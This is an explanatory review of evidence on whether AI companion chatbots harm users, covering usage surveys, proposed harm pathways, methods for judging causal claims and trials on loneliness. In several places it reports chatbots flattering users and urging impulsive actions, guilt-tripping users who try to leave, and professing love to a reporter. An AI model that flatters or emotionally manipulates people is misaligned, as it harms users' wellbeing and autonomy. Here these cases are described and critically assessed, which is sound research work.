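# Risks of AI companion chatbots to users and society: how to judge the evidence

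## What companion chatbots are and which harms are attributed to them

A companion chatbot is an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some people use a companion app, which is sold for this purpose, such as Replika or Character.AI. Many more use a general assistant, a chatbot designed for many tasks, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Users describe these systems as friends, confidants, therapists or partners, and often report that the conversations comfort them. Critics blame these systems for loneliness, dependence, delusions and suicides, and for changes in political views and in how people treat each other.

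### Companionship as a product and as a use

Researchers define AI companions differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), defines them as chatbots designed to engage users emotionally. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, by Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), includes any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, likewise treats companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category".

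The wider definition fits how people use chatbots. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, who all spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. Earlier studies they cite found that around a fifth of ChatGPT users treat it as a social and emotional companion, while about 10% of Replika users go to it for practical help. Manoli and colleagues' own results show that the uses overlap, but cannot be used to estimate how often, because the study recruited heavy users, partly from online groups devoted to each product. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which people unintentionally formed bonds with general assistants during ordinary work.

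If regulators define companion chatbots as only those sold for companionship, their rules will miss most companionship use, which happens on general-purpose chatbots. A broader definition would include that use, but a finding about Replika may not hold for ChatGPT, which has a different default character, different safeguards and a different mix of users.

### How a companion chatbot works

A companion chatbot is built around a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The model writes a reply by repeating that prediction many times. Fiction and online forums contain many examples of affection, longing and jealousy, so a model trained on them can produce text that expresses these emotions.

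The product then gives the model a persona, a written description of a character that the software places before the conversation so that the model replies in that character's voice. Replika's users pick a name, an avatar and a type of relationship, such as friend or romantic partner. People who use general assistants often set up something similar themselves. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 28% of the people it classed as companion users had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, and 19% had named it.

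A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the product stores past messages, or short notes about the user, and supplies the relevant ones to the model with each new message. For example, a chatbot can ask on Tuesday how Monday's job interview went because the product stored a note about it.

After a chatbot's first round of training, developers collect judgments about which replies people prefer and adjust the model towards those replies. People tend to like agreement and praise, so this process encourages sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree even when that makes replies less accurate or advice worse. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that the company said had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Developers can also optimise for engagement, meaning how much and how long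 people chat. Knox and colleagues note that the makers of XiaoIce, a popular Chinese companion chatbot, did so explicitly.

Finally, many apps send notifications in the character's voice to bring users back. Some also prompt users to stay when they try to leave. Knox and colleagues cite an analysis of popular companion apps in which the apps commonly responded to a user's goodbye by appealing to guilt, hinting that the user was about to miss something, or suggesting that the user could not leave without permission.

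### From ELIZA to general assistants

People confided in chatbots long before language models existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords and turned users' statements back into questions. If a user mentioned their mother, for example, it might prompt them to say more about their family. The program understood nothing, but some users told it private things. This disturbed Weizenbaum enough that he became a critic of the technology.

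People also became attached to later products without conversing with them. Children in the 1990s grieved when their Tamagotchi virtual pets died of neglect, and owners of AIBO robot dogs in Japan held mourning ceremonies after Sony stopped repairing them.

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014, and Replika followed in 2017. Replika's popularity surged during COVID-19 social distancing, and its users protested in 2023 when the company restricted erotic role-play. Character.AI opened to the public in 2022 with a different design, in which users write and share characters. Knox and colleagues found a character there named "possessive boyfriend".

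ChatGPT appeared in the same year and reached 100 million users within two months. OpenAI presented it as a tool for tasks, but when the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users mourned the old model as they would a companion. OpenAI temporarily restored it and began making the new one "warmer and friendlier", as Manoli and colleagues recount. By then, companies were also deliberately adding companion features to general assistants. Elon Musk's company xAI added companion characters to its Grok app in 2025, including one that pushed flirtatious and sexually explicit role-play.

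### How many people use them, and why

Published usage figures count different things and are easy to confuse. Registered users are all the accounts ever opened, including abandoned ones. Monthly active users are the people who opened the product in a given month. A survey counts respondents who report a certain use, and its result depends heavily on how the question is worded.

Manoli and colleagues report that Replika had 2 million users in early 2018 and over 30 million by August 2024, but they don't state whether these are registered or active users. A running total of sign-ups would grow like this even if most people soon left. Bengio and colleagues report that some companion apps have "tens of millions of active users", and Knox and colleagues report millions of users each for Character.AI, XiaoIce and Replika. None of these figures measures how many people have a lasting relationship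 with a chatbot.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

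Elon University's May 2026 survey produced a much higher figure, classifying 27% of adult internet users in the US as "AI companion users". Most of the gap comes from the definition, which included anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, among them entertainment and advice on personal matters. Only 20% of this group had used one when feeling lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. The 20% amounts to a little over 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%. In the past six months, 83% of the group had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

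A figure for companion apps alone should therefore be small, but Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of 1,000 US adults said they had tried one, and 8% called themselves frequent users. Verasight simply asked whether respondents had ever used "AI companion apps", and some may well have counted ChatGPT. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about one in ten adults or fewer used Character.AI.

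The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on a survey of 2,028 UK adults that grouped companionship, emotional support and social interaction together. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* reports that a third had used AI for these purposes in the past year. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) reports that nearly 10% did so weekly and 4% daily. GMX adds that 5% used chatbots designed as friends or romantic partners. The institute reports which products were used only for people with some companionship use, so the 5% is probably a share of that third, not of all adults. Younger people report more use of AI for companionship. In a Gallup survey of 15- to 22-year-olds in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

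In a survey of 404 regular companion users that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, users gave enjoyment and curiosity, rather than loneliness, as their main reasons for using chatbots. Passing the time and reducing stress came next, followed by companionship. The heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed valued emotional warmth and personal replies, but also things no human friend can offer, such as constant availability and limitless patience. Many felt deeply attached to the chatbot but denied that it had "real" human qualities. Among the companion users in Elon University's survey, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and 38% sometimes chatted with it just to feel less alone. Still, 59% preferred talking with friends and family, while 11% preferred AI, and 36% would not miss their personal conversations with the chatbot at all.

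### The harms and how they might come about

Yam (2026) reports in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that more American adults think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support. On loneliness, 39% said chatbots hurt and 19% said they help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*. Users were more positive in Elon University's survey, where 77% of companion users often or sometimes felt better after an interaction and 16% felt worse. However, 35% found that their chatbot at times agreed with them too much, and 15% that it made them feel less in touch with reality. Neither set of answers measures the effects of using chatbots, since a person can feel better after every conversation and still see less of their friends over a year.

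Knox and colleagues offer the most systematic account of how harm might arise. Their causal map links eight causes, such as commercial incentives, training data and objectives that reward engagement, to 18 traits that a companion chatbot may have. It then links those traits to 11 harms, including reduced autonomy, poorer human relationships and death. The map includes no feedback loops.

One of the traits is that the relationship has no natural endpoint, because software does not age and companies have reason to keep their subscribers. The user may then feel responsible for the chatbot's welfare. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the chatbot if he could no longer talk to it, and who could not bring himself to delete the account. On the map, this is a loss of autonomy, which is likely to lower well-being.

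Their definition of harm also affects how to read the evidence. They count a chatbot as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be without it, or worse off than they would be with a more responsibly designed one. A chatbot could therefore be better than no companion at all and still count as harmful because a better design was available. An experiment that compares users with non-users makes only the first comparison.

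Sorted by the kind of harm that critics allege, the main proposed pathways run as follows.

| Alleged harm | Pathway proposed by Knox and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | A chatbot that sounds jealous or needy when the user mentions other people leads the user to see less of them. |
| Dependence | The chatbot never moves away or ends the relationship, so the user finds no natural point to stop, and grieves if the company withdraws the product. |
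| Suicide, violence and delusions | A sycophantic chatbot agrees where a friend would object, and a delusion or a dangerous plan grows unchecked. |
| Harm to minors | A young user takes a possessive chatbot as a model of how partners behave and later finds it harder to form secure bonds. |
| Uncritical trust | The chatbot can express warmth without effort or limit, and the user trusts it more than it deserves. |
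| Political influence | The chatbot combines persuasive skill with intimate knowledge of an attached user, and whoever controls it can steer many users at once. |
| Changed norms | The chatbot tolerates orders and abuse, and the user carries the habit over to other people. |
| Commercial exploitation | A company that profits from longer use has reason to build in displays of need, which cost the user time and money. |

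Knox and colleagues present every arrow in the map as a hypothesis for others to test. They gathered the traits from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and kept those they found plausibly harmful, so being on the list doesn't indicate how common or serious a trait is. Some traits are documented in transcripts. For instance, a 2023 version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter that he did not love his wife and was in love with the chatbot instead. Such transcripts prove that the behaviour occurs, but not how it affects users.

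How companion chatbots might change society is even more speculative. People's opinions and tastes may drift towards the average if millions of them talk to much the same model, or drift apart if each person's chatbot agrees with whatever that person already thinks. Knox and colleagues expect that both could happen and doubt that the two effects would cancel out.

### What the International AI Safety Report concluded

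In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called the evidence on the psychological effects of companion chatbots "early-stage and mixed". Some of the studies they reviewed link heavy use to greater loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. In others, chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect on dependence and social health. The outcome appears to depend on the user, the design of the chatbot and the pattern of use. Bengio and colleagues also found some support for benefits, mainly small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression with chatbots designed for mental health care.

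Bengio and colleagues were cautious about the most serious outcomes, finding "no clear evidence that chatbot usage causes any particular mental health issue". Systematic studies were lacking, and outside researchers had little access to records of real conversations. They did have OpenAI's own estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it and about 0.07% showed signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 0.07% is roughly 490,000 people a week. On the same base, 0.15% is just over a million.

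These numbers measure how many people in difficulty are talking to a chatbot, but not how many are in difficulty because of it. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which existing vulnerabilities led people to use chatbots more. That alone would produce a link between heavy use and poor mental health, even if chatbots did not contribute to it. They are concerned that chatbots may also be most likely to amplify symptoms in these same people.

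## How to judge a claim that a companion chatbot causes harm

To judge whether a chatbot harmed its users or merely attracted people who were already struggling, one can work through five questions, in this order:

1. What are the outcome, the exposure and the comparison?
2. What kind of study produced the evidence?
3. How large is the effect?
4. Could the study have detected this harm at all?
5. Do its users and its product match the case in hand?

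If a claim fails an early check in the list, the later checks are often unnecessary. For example, even a large effect is no reason to believe the claim if the study compares the wrong groups.

### Outcome, exposure and comparison

"Companion chatbots make people lonely" is too vague to test. A testable version would specify an exposure, an outcome and a comparison. One example is that adults who talk to a companion app for half an hour a day score higher on a loneliness scale after a year than they would have without the app. Researchers can't observe how the same people would have scored without it, so they need a substitute, such as similar people who don't use the app.

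The question a study answers depends on what it compares chatbot use with. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because every participant used a chatbot.

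A trial that compares two chatbots can show that one is worse than the other, but not whether either is worse than using no chatbot, because both may be harmful or both helpful. A trial of two cigarette brands could find no difference between them even though both cause cancer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compared warmer and colder versions of one chatbot over a month. They also followed people who talked to it only once, but participants were not randomly assigned to one conversation or a month of them, so that comparison is weaker. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) includes an experiment with a control condition, but the experiment lasted only seven days.

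The right comparison depends on the decision. A regulator considering a ban needs to know how users would fare without the product, while a developer choosing between two personas needs to know which is safer.

### What each kind of study can show

A case report describes what happened to one person. It can reveal a harm that nobody had looked for and suggest how it came about. It is more persuasive if the symptoms began after heavy use, eased when the person stopped, and came back when they started again. But it can't show how common the harm is, and nobody knows how that person would have fared without the chatbot.

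Court filings have the same limits, and lawyers write them to win a case. A transcript in a filing can be good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but the claim that its replies caused a death remains an allegation until a court has examined it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) calls case reports and untested allegations "neither population-representative nor causal".

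Interviews and forum posts show how users understand a harm, but the findings depend on which users are studied. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) draws on interviews with continuing users, so it covers only harms visible "from within continued use" and misses anyone who quit in distress. *Frictionless Love* (2026) analyses Reddit posts, which may over-represent very engaged users and people with extreme experiences, good or bad.

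A survey asks many people the same questions at one time. With a representative sample, it can estimate how common a problem is. It is much weaker evidence about causes, because people choose whether to use a chatbot. Suppose companion chatbots have no effect on loneliness but appeal more to lonely people. Of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely, and 40% of them use a companion, compared with 10% of the other 800. Half of the users would then be lonely, compared with about 14% of non-users.

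| | Users | Non-users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Not lonely | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |
| Share who are lonely | 50% | 14% | 20% |

A newspaper could truthfully report that users are more than three times as likely to be lonely as non-users, although using a companion made nobody lonelier.

Self-selection can also make a chatbot look beneficial. In Guangzhou, China, older adults who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, according to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. The chatbots may have made them less lonely, or older people who are comfortable with new technology may also keep up with more friends. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) links heavier use to smaller social networks, but the chatbots may have displaced friends, or people who already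 had few friends may have turned to chatbots. Much of the research has this weakness. Of the 36 articles on AI dependence that Diel and colleagues reviewed, 19 reported correlations from a single point in time and only one was an experiment.

Panel studies survey the same people repeatedly, which helps establish what came first. In the example above, a survey before anyone had a companion would show that the 80 lonely users were already lonely. Researchers can then compare people who started out equally lonely. They still cannot rule out a third cause, such as a divorce between two surveys that makes someone both lonelier and more likely to turn to a chatbot.

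Lasting differences between people also make the evidence harder to interpret, since a shy person may report more loneliness and more chatbot use in every round. Some statistical models separate these differences from changes within a person, but they don't always work. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* used such a model in a three-round study. The model failed to reach a stable solution, and the researchers claim only that perceived support from chatbots predicted later outcomes.

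Panel studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) began with 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 completed the second survey about a year later. The researchers applied a statistical correction, which depends on assumptions about why the others dropped out.

A randomised trial deals with self-selection by assigning participants to conditions at random, so the groups start out alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. This protection covers only what the researchers assigned. Fang and colleagues assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Those who talked longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent, but because they chose how long to talk, this finding is as open to self-selection as one from a survey.

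Adjusting a trial's results for what participants did after assignment can make the groups less comparable. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants assigned the expressive voice talked to the chatbot for about 6.2 minutes a day, and those assigned text for about 4.4. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found less loneliness among voice users. But the assigned chatbot had affected how long people talked, so people with equal times in the two groups may differ in other ways. Another abstract of the same trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions". It is safest to look first at the difference between the assigned groups, before any adjustment for later behavior.

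Chat logs record what a chatbot wrote, which users may misremember, but they leave out most of what happens after the user closes the app. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), for example, analyses conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. The researchers may have missed compulsive returns to the app, or friendships that faded without the user mentioning it. People who donate their chats may also differ from those who don't.

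A large number of messages can also come from very few people. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, describes an analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 users, all of whom said they had suffered severe psychological harm. We can learn from their logs how a harmful conversation unfolds, but not how often conversations turn harmful.

Researchers can also test chatbots with simulated users, which lets them try situations too dangerous for real people and test several products with the same crisis. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) uses five invented personas, which the researchers consider suitable for stress testing but not as copies of real users. Diel and colleagues add that a real user may ignore a bad reply. Such tests typically start with an empty chat history, but replies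 can get worse as a conversation goes on. A failed test therefore shows that a product has a defect, but not how many people it harms.

### The size of the effect

A statistically significant result would rarely arise by chance if there were no real effect. In a large study, even a tiny effect can be significant. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary, to compare them across questionnaires.

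In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics with the chatbot for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations (SD) worse than people who discussed politics, a statistically significant difference. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who discussed emotions would be worse off about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no gap. A gap of 0.5 SD would raise that to 64. These figures assume that scores are normally distributed, and come from dividing the gap by the square root of 2 and looking up the result in the normal distribution.

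A small average effect can still matter when millions of people are exposed. Suppose that 10% of unexposed people score badly enough to need treatment. If exposure makes everyone's score worse by 0.06 SD, about 11.1% of exposed people score that badly. That is roughly one extra person for every 90 exposed, or about 110,000 among 10 million users. An average of 0.06 SD could also come from a large effect on a few people and none on the rest.

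The 90 in this example is a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one more to have the bad outcome. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between the exposed group and the comparison group. Kirk and colleagues calculated a number needed to harm of 23 for a pattern in which people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which means a difference in risk of about 4 percentage points. They compared a warm chatbot with a cold one, so the figure does not measure the risk of using a chatbot compared with not using one. The pattern is also not a diagnosis.

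The number needed to harm is useful for interpreting headlines that claim something "doubles the risk". Doubling a risk of 10% harms one extra person in 10, whereas doubling a risk of 1 in 100,000 harms one extra person in 100,000. The number doesn't measure severity, and one additional suicide per 100,000 users may be worse than one additional case of mild overuse per 10.

### Whether the study could have detected the harm

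"No effect found" means that the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. They can conclude that there is no effect large enough to worry about only if the confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is narrow enough to exclude effects of that size.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 participants. If a trial of that size split its participants evenly into two groups and compared their scores once, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.29 SD either side of the result. Even a result of zero would be compatible with a noticeable harm or benefit. Larger samples and measurements taken before the trial narrow the interval. Kirk and colleagues found a difference of zero in emotional health between users of warm and cold chatbots, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05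 SD. This is good evidence that any average difference between those two groups over a month was very small.

Even a precise average reveals little about rare harms. Suppose that 2,000 people use a chatbot in a trial and none of them has a serious event, such as a suicide attempt. This result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 2,000, because at that rate a trial of this size would have about a 5% chance of recording no events. Among 10 million users, there could still be as many as 15,000 cases over a period as long as the trial. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 participants with no events. They would also need a comparison group to estimate how many events the chatbot caused, since some would happen without it.

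A study can miss harm if the people who were harmed drop out. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, but the final sample was 981. Among other criteria, they excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days running or sent few messages. A participant who stopped because the conversations were upsetting could therefore have been excluded. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of those who started using the chatbot reached the end.

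The questionnaire may also fail to capture the harm. Some researchers measure loneliness with a single question, which is quick, but the answer depends heavily on how people interpret the wording and how they feel that day. Longer scales, such as the eight-question version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, average out some of this noise and cover more aspects of loneliness. The choice of measure can change the conclusion, as in Folk and Dunn's 12-month panel study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation on a single question, but did not significantly predict less social connection on a broader measure. Chatbots might affect isolation but not connection, or the single-question result might be due to chance. A claim that rests on one question needs to be confirmed with a fuller scale.

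Measures of dependence are worse. Researchers adapted many of them from scales for addiction to social media, smartphones or the internet. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Fang and colleagues used, is based on smartphone addiction questions, according to *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*. A similar scale in *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* includes the statement "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence". A student with an essay due might agree with this without feeling any bond with a chatbot.

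Other scales were originally designed to measure dependence on people. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* replaced references to romantic partners with references to AI. This comes closer to measuring companionship, but it assumes that feelings that signal a problem in a relationship with a person also signal one when they are about a chatbot. Diel and colleagues note that nobody has yet checked such scores against clinical assessments, and that some scales mix emotional dependence with reliance on AI for practical tasks.

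Without that check, there is no agreed score at which someone counts as dependent. The scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, for example, has no clinical cut-off. A headline percentage of "addicted" users may therefore be based on a cut-off that the researchers chose themselves.

Results from different scales are also hard to combine. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* counts at least seven instruments, each supported by only a few studies. Labels don't reliably show what a study measured, so it helps to read the questions themselves. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found one in which "problematic AI use" meant plagiarism and cheating.

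### Whether the users and the product match

A sound study may still have examined people unlike those the claim is about. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion app, and participants averaged about five minutes a day with the chatbot, far less than the heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues surveyed. More than half of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed involved college or university students, and 17 of the 37 took place in China. Their results may not hold for a 75-year-old widower or a 13-year-old child.

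The product a study tested matters as much. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and they caution that other companies' models may have fewer safeguards. OpenAI has since replaced that model. JCOTS warns that older findings may not be reliable, even for a product with the same name, because companies keep changing their chatbots.

A study that doesn't quite match the claim can still be useful if one can work out whether the mismatch makes the risk look larger or smaller. A study of people who use a general assistant for five minutes a day probably understates the risk to someone who spends hours in romantic role-play on an app with weaker safeguards. Logs from people who came forward because a chatbot had harmed them overstate how often harm occurs. When a company has replaced the model since the study, it is usually unclear whether the old finding overstates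 or understates the current risk, so the finding is mainly a reason to test the new model.

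## Loneliness and time with other people

Supporters of companion chatbots argue that they relieve loneliness, while critics argue that they deepen it by replacing other people. Loneliness is the distress of having less company, or less satisfying company, than one wants. Social isolation is having little contact with others, whether or not this is distressing.

Most of the evidence comes from studies of general assistants or of chatbots that researchers built for an experiment. The exceptions below are a trial of Replika, an analysis of posts by Replika users and two surveys of Character.AI users.

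### Relief after a single conversation

The claim that companion chatbots relieve loneliness rests largely on experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. One experiment randomly assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes chatting with a companion-style chatbot, chatting with another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with a talkative persona named Jessie. Participants rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

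| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Loneliness fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation both after using the chatbot and after chatting with a person, which is the source of the claim that a chatbot eases loneliness as well as a person does. The smaller fall after YouTube could be due to chance. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the chatbot and the person, calculated from the published test statistics, runs roughly 7 points either side of zero, so one could have helped twice as much as the other. The person was also a stranger typing for 15 minutes, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot compares with a friend. People who did nothing had to sit alone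 without any device, which made them lonelier, so comparing the chatbot with that group exaggerates its benefit.

De Freitas and colleagues excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly over a comprehension question that many seem to have misread. The results held when they put those people back in.

In a longer experiment, 314 people completed a week of daily 15-minute chats with a chatbot, while 362 people in a control group only answered the daily questions. De Freitas and colleagues report that the chatbot reduced loneliness consistently over the week. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, further experiments tested different kinds of chatbot. A deliberately useless one had no effect on loneliness, a helpful one without empathy had a small effect, and an empathetic, upbeat one had the largest. The researchers conclude that the relief comes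 partly from a competent conversation but mainly from feeling heard.

### Trials lasting two to four weeks

Feeling better right after a chat with a chatbot may not make a person less lonely two weeks later. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had each student do one of three things every day for two weeks: text with a supportive chatbot called Sam, text with a randomly chosen first-year student, or write a one-sentence journal entry. Students who used the chatbot reported less negative mood than those who kept the journal, but only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026).

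Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students sent eight to ten messages a day in both kinds of chat, according to 404 Media. Only the students with human partners benefited, even though they got no more sympathy or conversation. In UBC Psychology's version of the article, Li suggests that people get a lot from a chatbot but never get to give anything back. It may also matter that a fellow first-year could become a friend. Students paired with a person were the most likely to keep texting after the study ended. The advantage might be smaller for someone who is housebound and could not meet the other person.

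Guingrich and Graziano had participants spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, measured with the full 20-question UCLA scale, or in social health, a score based on questions about relationships and belonging. On days 7 and 14, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale on day 7), but this difference had disappeared by day 21. The chats may have reminded people that they wanted company, or the word games may have distracted people from a wish that the chats did not satisfy.

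Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but their social health scores were no better. A user's belief that a chatbot has improved their social life is therefore weak evidence that it has. Guingrich and Graziano also asked participants not to share sensitive information with Replika, which may have made their conversations shallower than those of people who choose to use the app.

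The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, was much larger, with 981 participants and over 300,000 messages. All of them used ChatGPT, so the trial can only compare different ways of using it. After adjustment for time spent, people assigned personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, by well under a tenth of a standard deviation. The better-known link between heavier use and loneliness is a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT.

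To accompany another team's study, OpenAI used software to analyze almost 40 million ChatGPT conversations, according to The Star's *Generative AI* (2025). *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* explains that both teams used the same set of automated classifiers to detect emotional content. The Star reports that intensive use was associated with more loneliness and dependence. Even a sample this large can't rule out self-selection, because people who are already lonely may use chatbots more.

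Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. They compared this group with a control group that carried on as usual, a comparison Fang and colleagues lacked. The conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, lowered life satisfaction and led people to eat more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, gives the sample size as 12,365 and adds that the AI group spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

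This trial is the strongest evidence so far that regular personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier. The effect may still be small. In the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers calculated that 8,000 participants would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 SD. Fréget and colleagues call the effects "consistently adverse", which describes their direction, not their size.

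The AI may not be the only cause either. The treatment group had to do two new things every day: use AI and dwell on personal matters. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, but a diary might do the same. Fang and colleagues found slightly greater loneliness with personal topics, which fits this explanation because everyone in that trial used the same model. A control group that wrote about personal matters every day without AI would help separate the effect of using AI from the effect of dwelling on personal matters.

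### A year of ordinary use

Evidence on longer use comes from surveys. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation, measured with a single question, but did not predict lower scores on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected on the broader measure went on to use chatbots more.

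Noise in the single-question scores may explain part of this split. A noisy score is a poor predictor, so the broader measure had a better chance of showing that people who lack connection turn to chatbots. But noise should also have made it harder to find an effect of chatbot use on the single-question score, and that is where Folk and Dunn found one.

One explanation, apart from chance, is that the broader measure is more stable, so slowly fading friendships may take more than a year to affect it. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

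If both links are real, they form a loop in which loneliness leads people to chatbots and chatbots make them lonelier. The causal map by Knox and colleagues leaves out loops of this kind. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the first link intuitive and the second more surprising and important. The first link has better support because it appeared on the sounder measure.

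### People with few others to turn to

An average can hide different effects on people with many friends and people with few. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Those with smaller social networks were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using it. People who gave that reason reported lower well-being than other users, by 0.48 on the study's standardised scale, which covered loneliness, support, mood and life satisfaction.

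Intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall. But people who came for companionship had lower well-being, and the shortfall was larger among those who used the app intensively or confided in it a great deal. Total time on an app may therefore be a poor warning sign unless we also know what the person uses it for. Asking users why they use it isn't always enough, because only 12% named companionship as their main reason, while 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

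If chatbots made up for missing friends, having a small social network should matter less to the well-being of people who use chatbots for company. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that it does. But their survey was done only once and self-selection could explain its results, so it cannot support the headline claim of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

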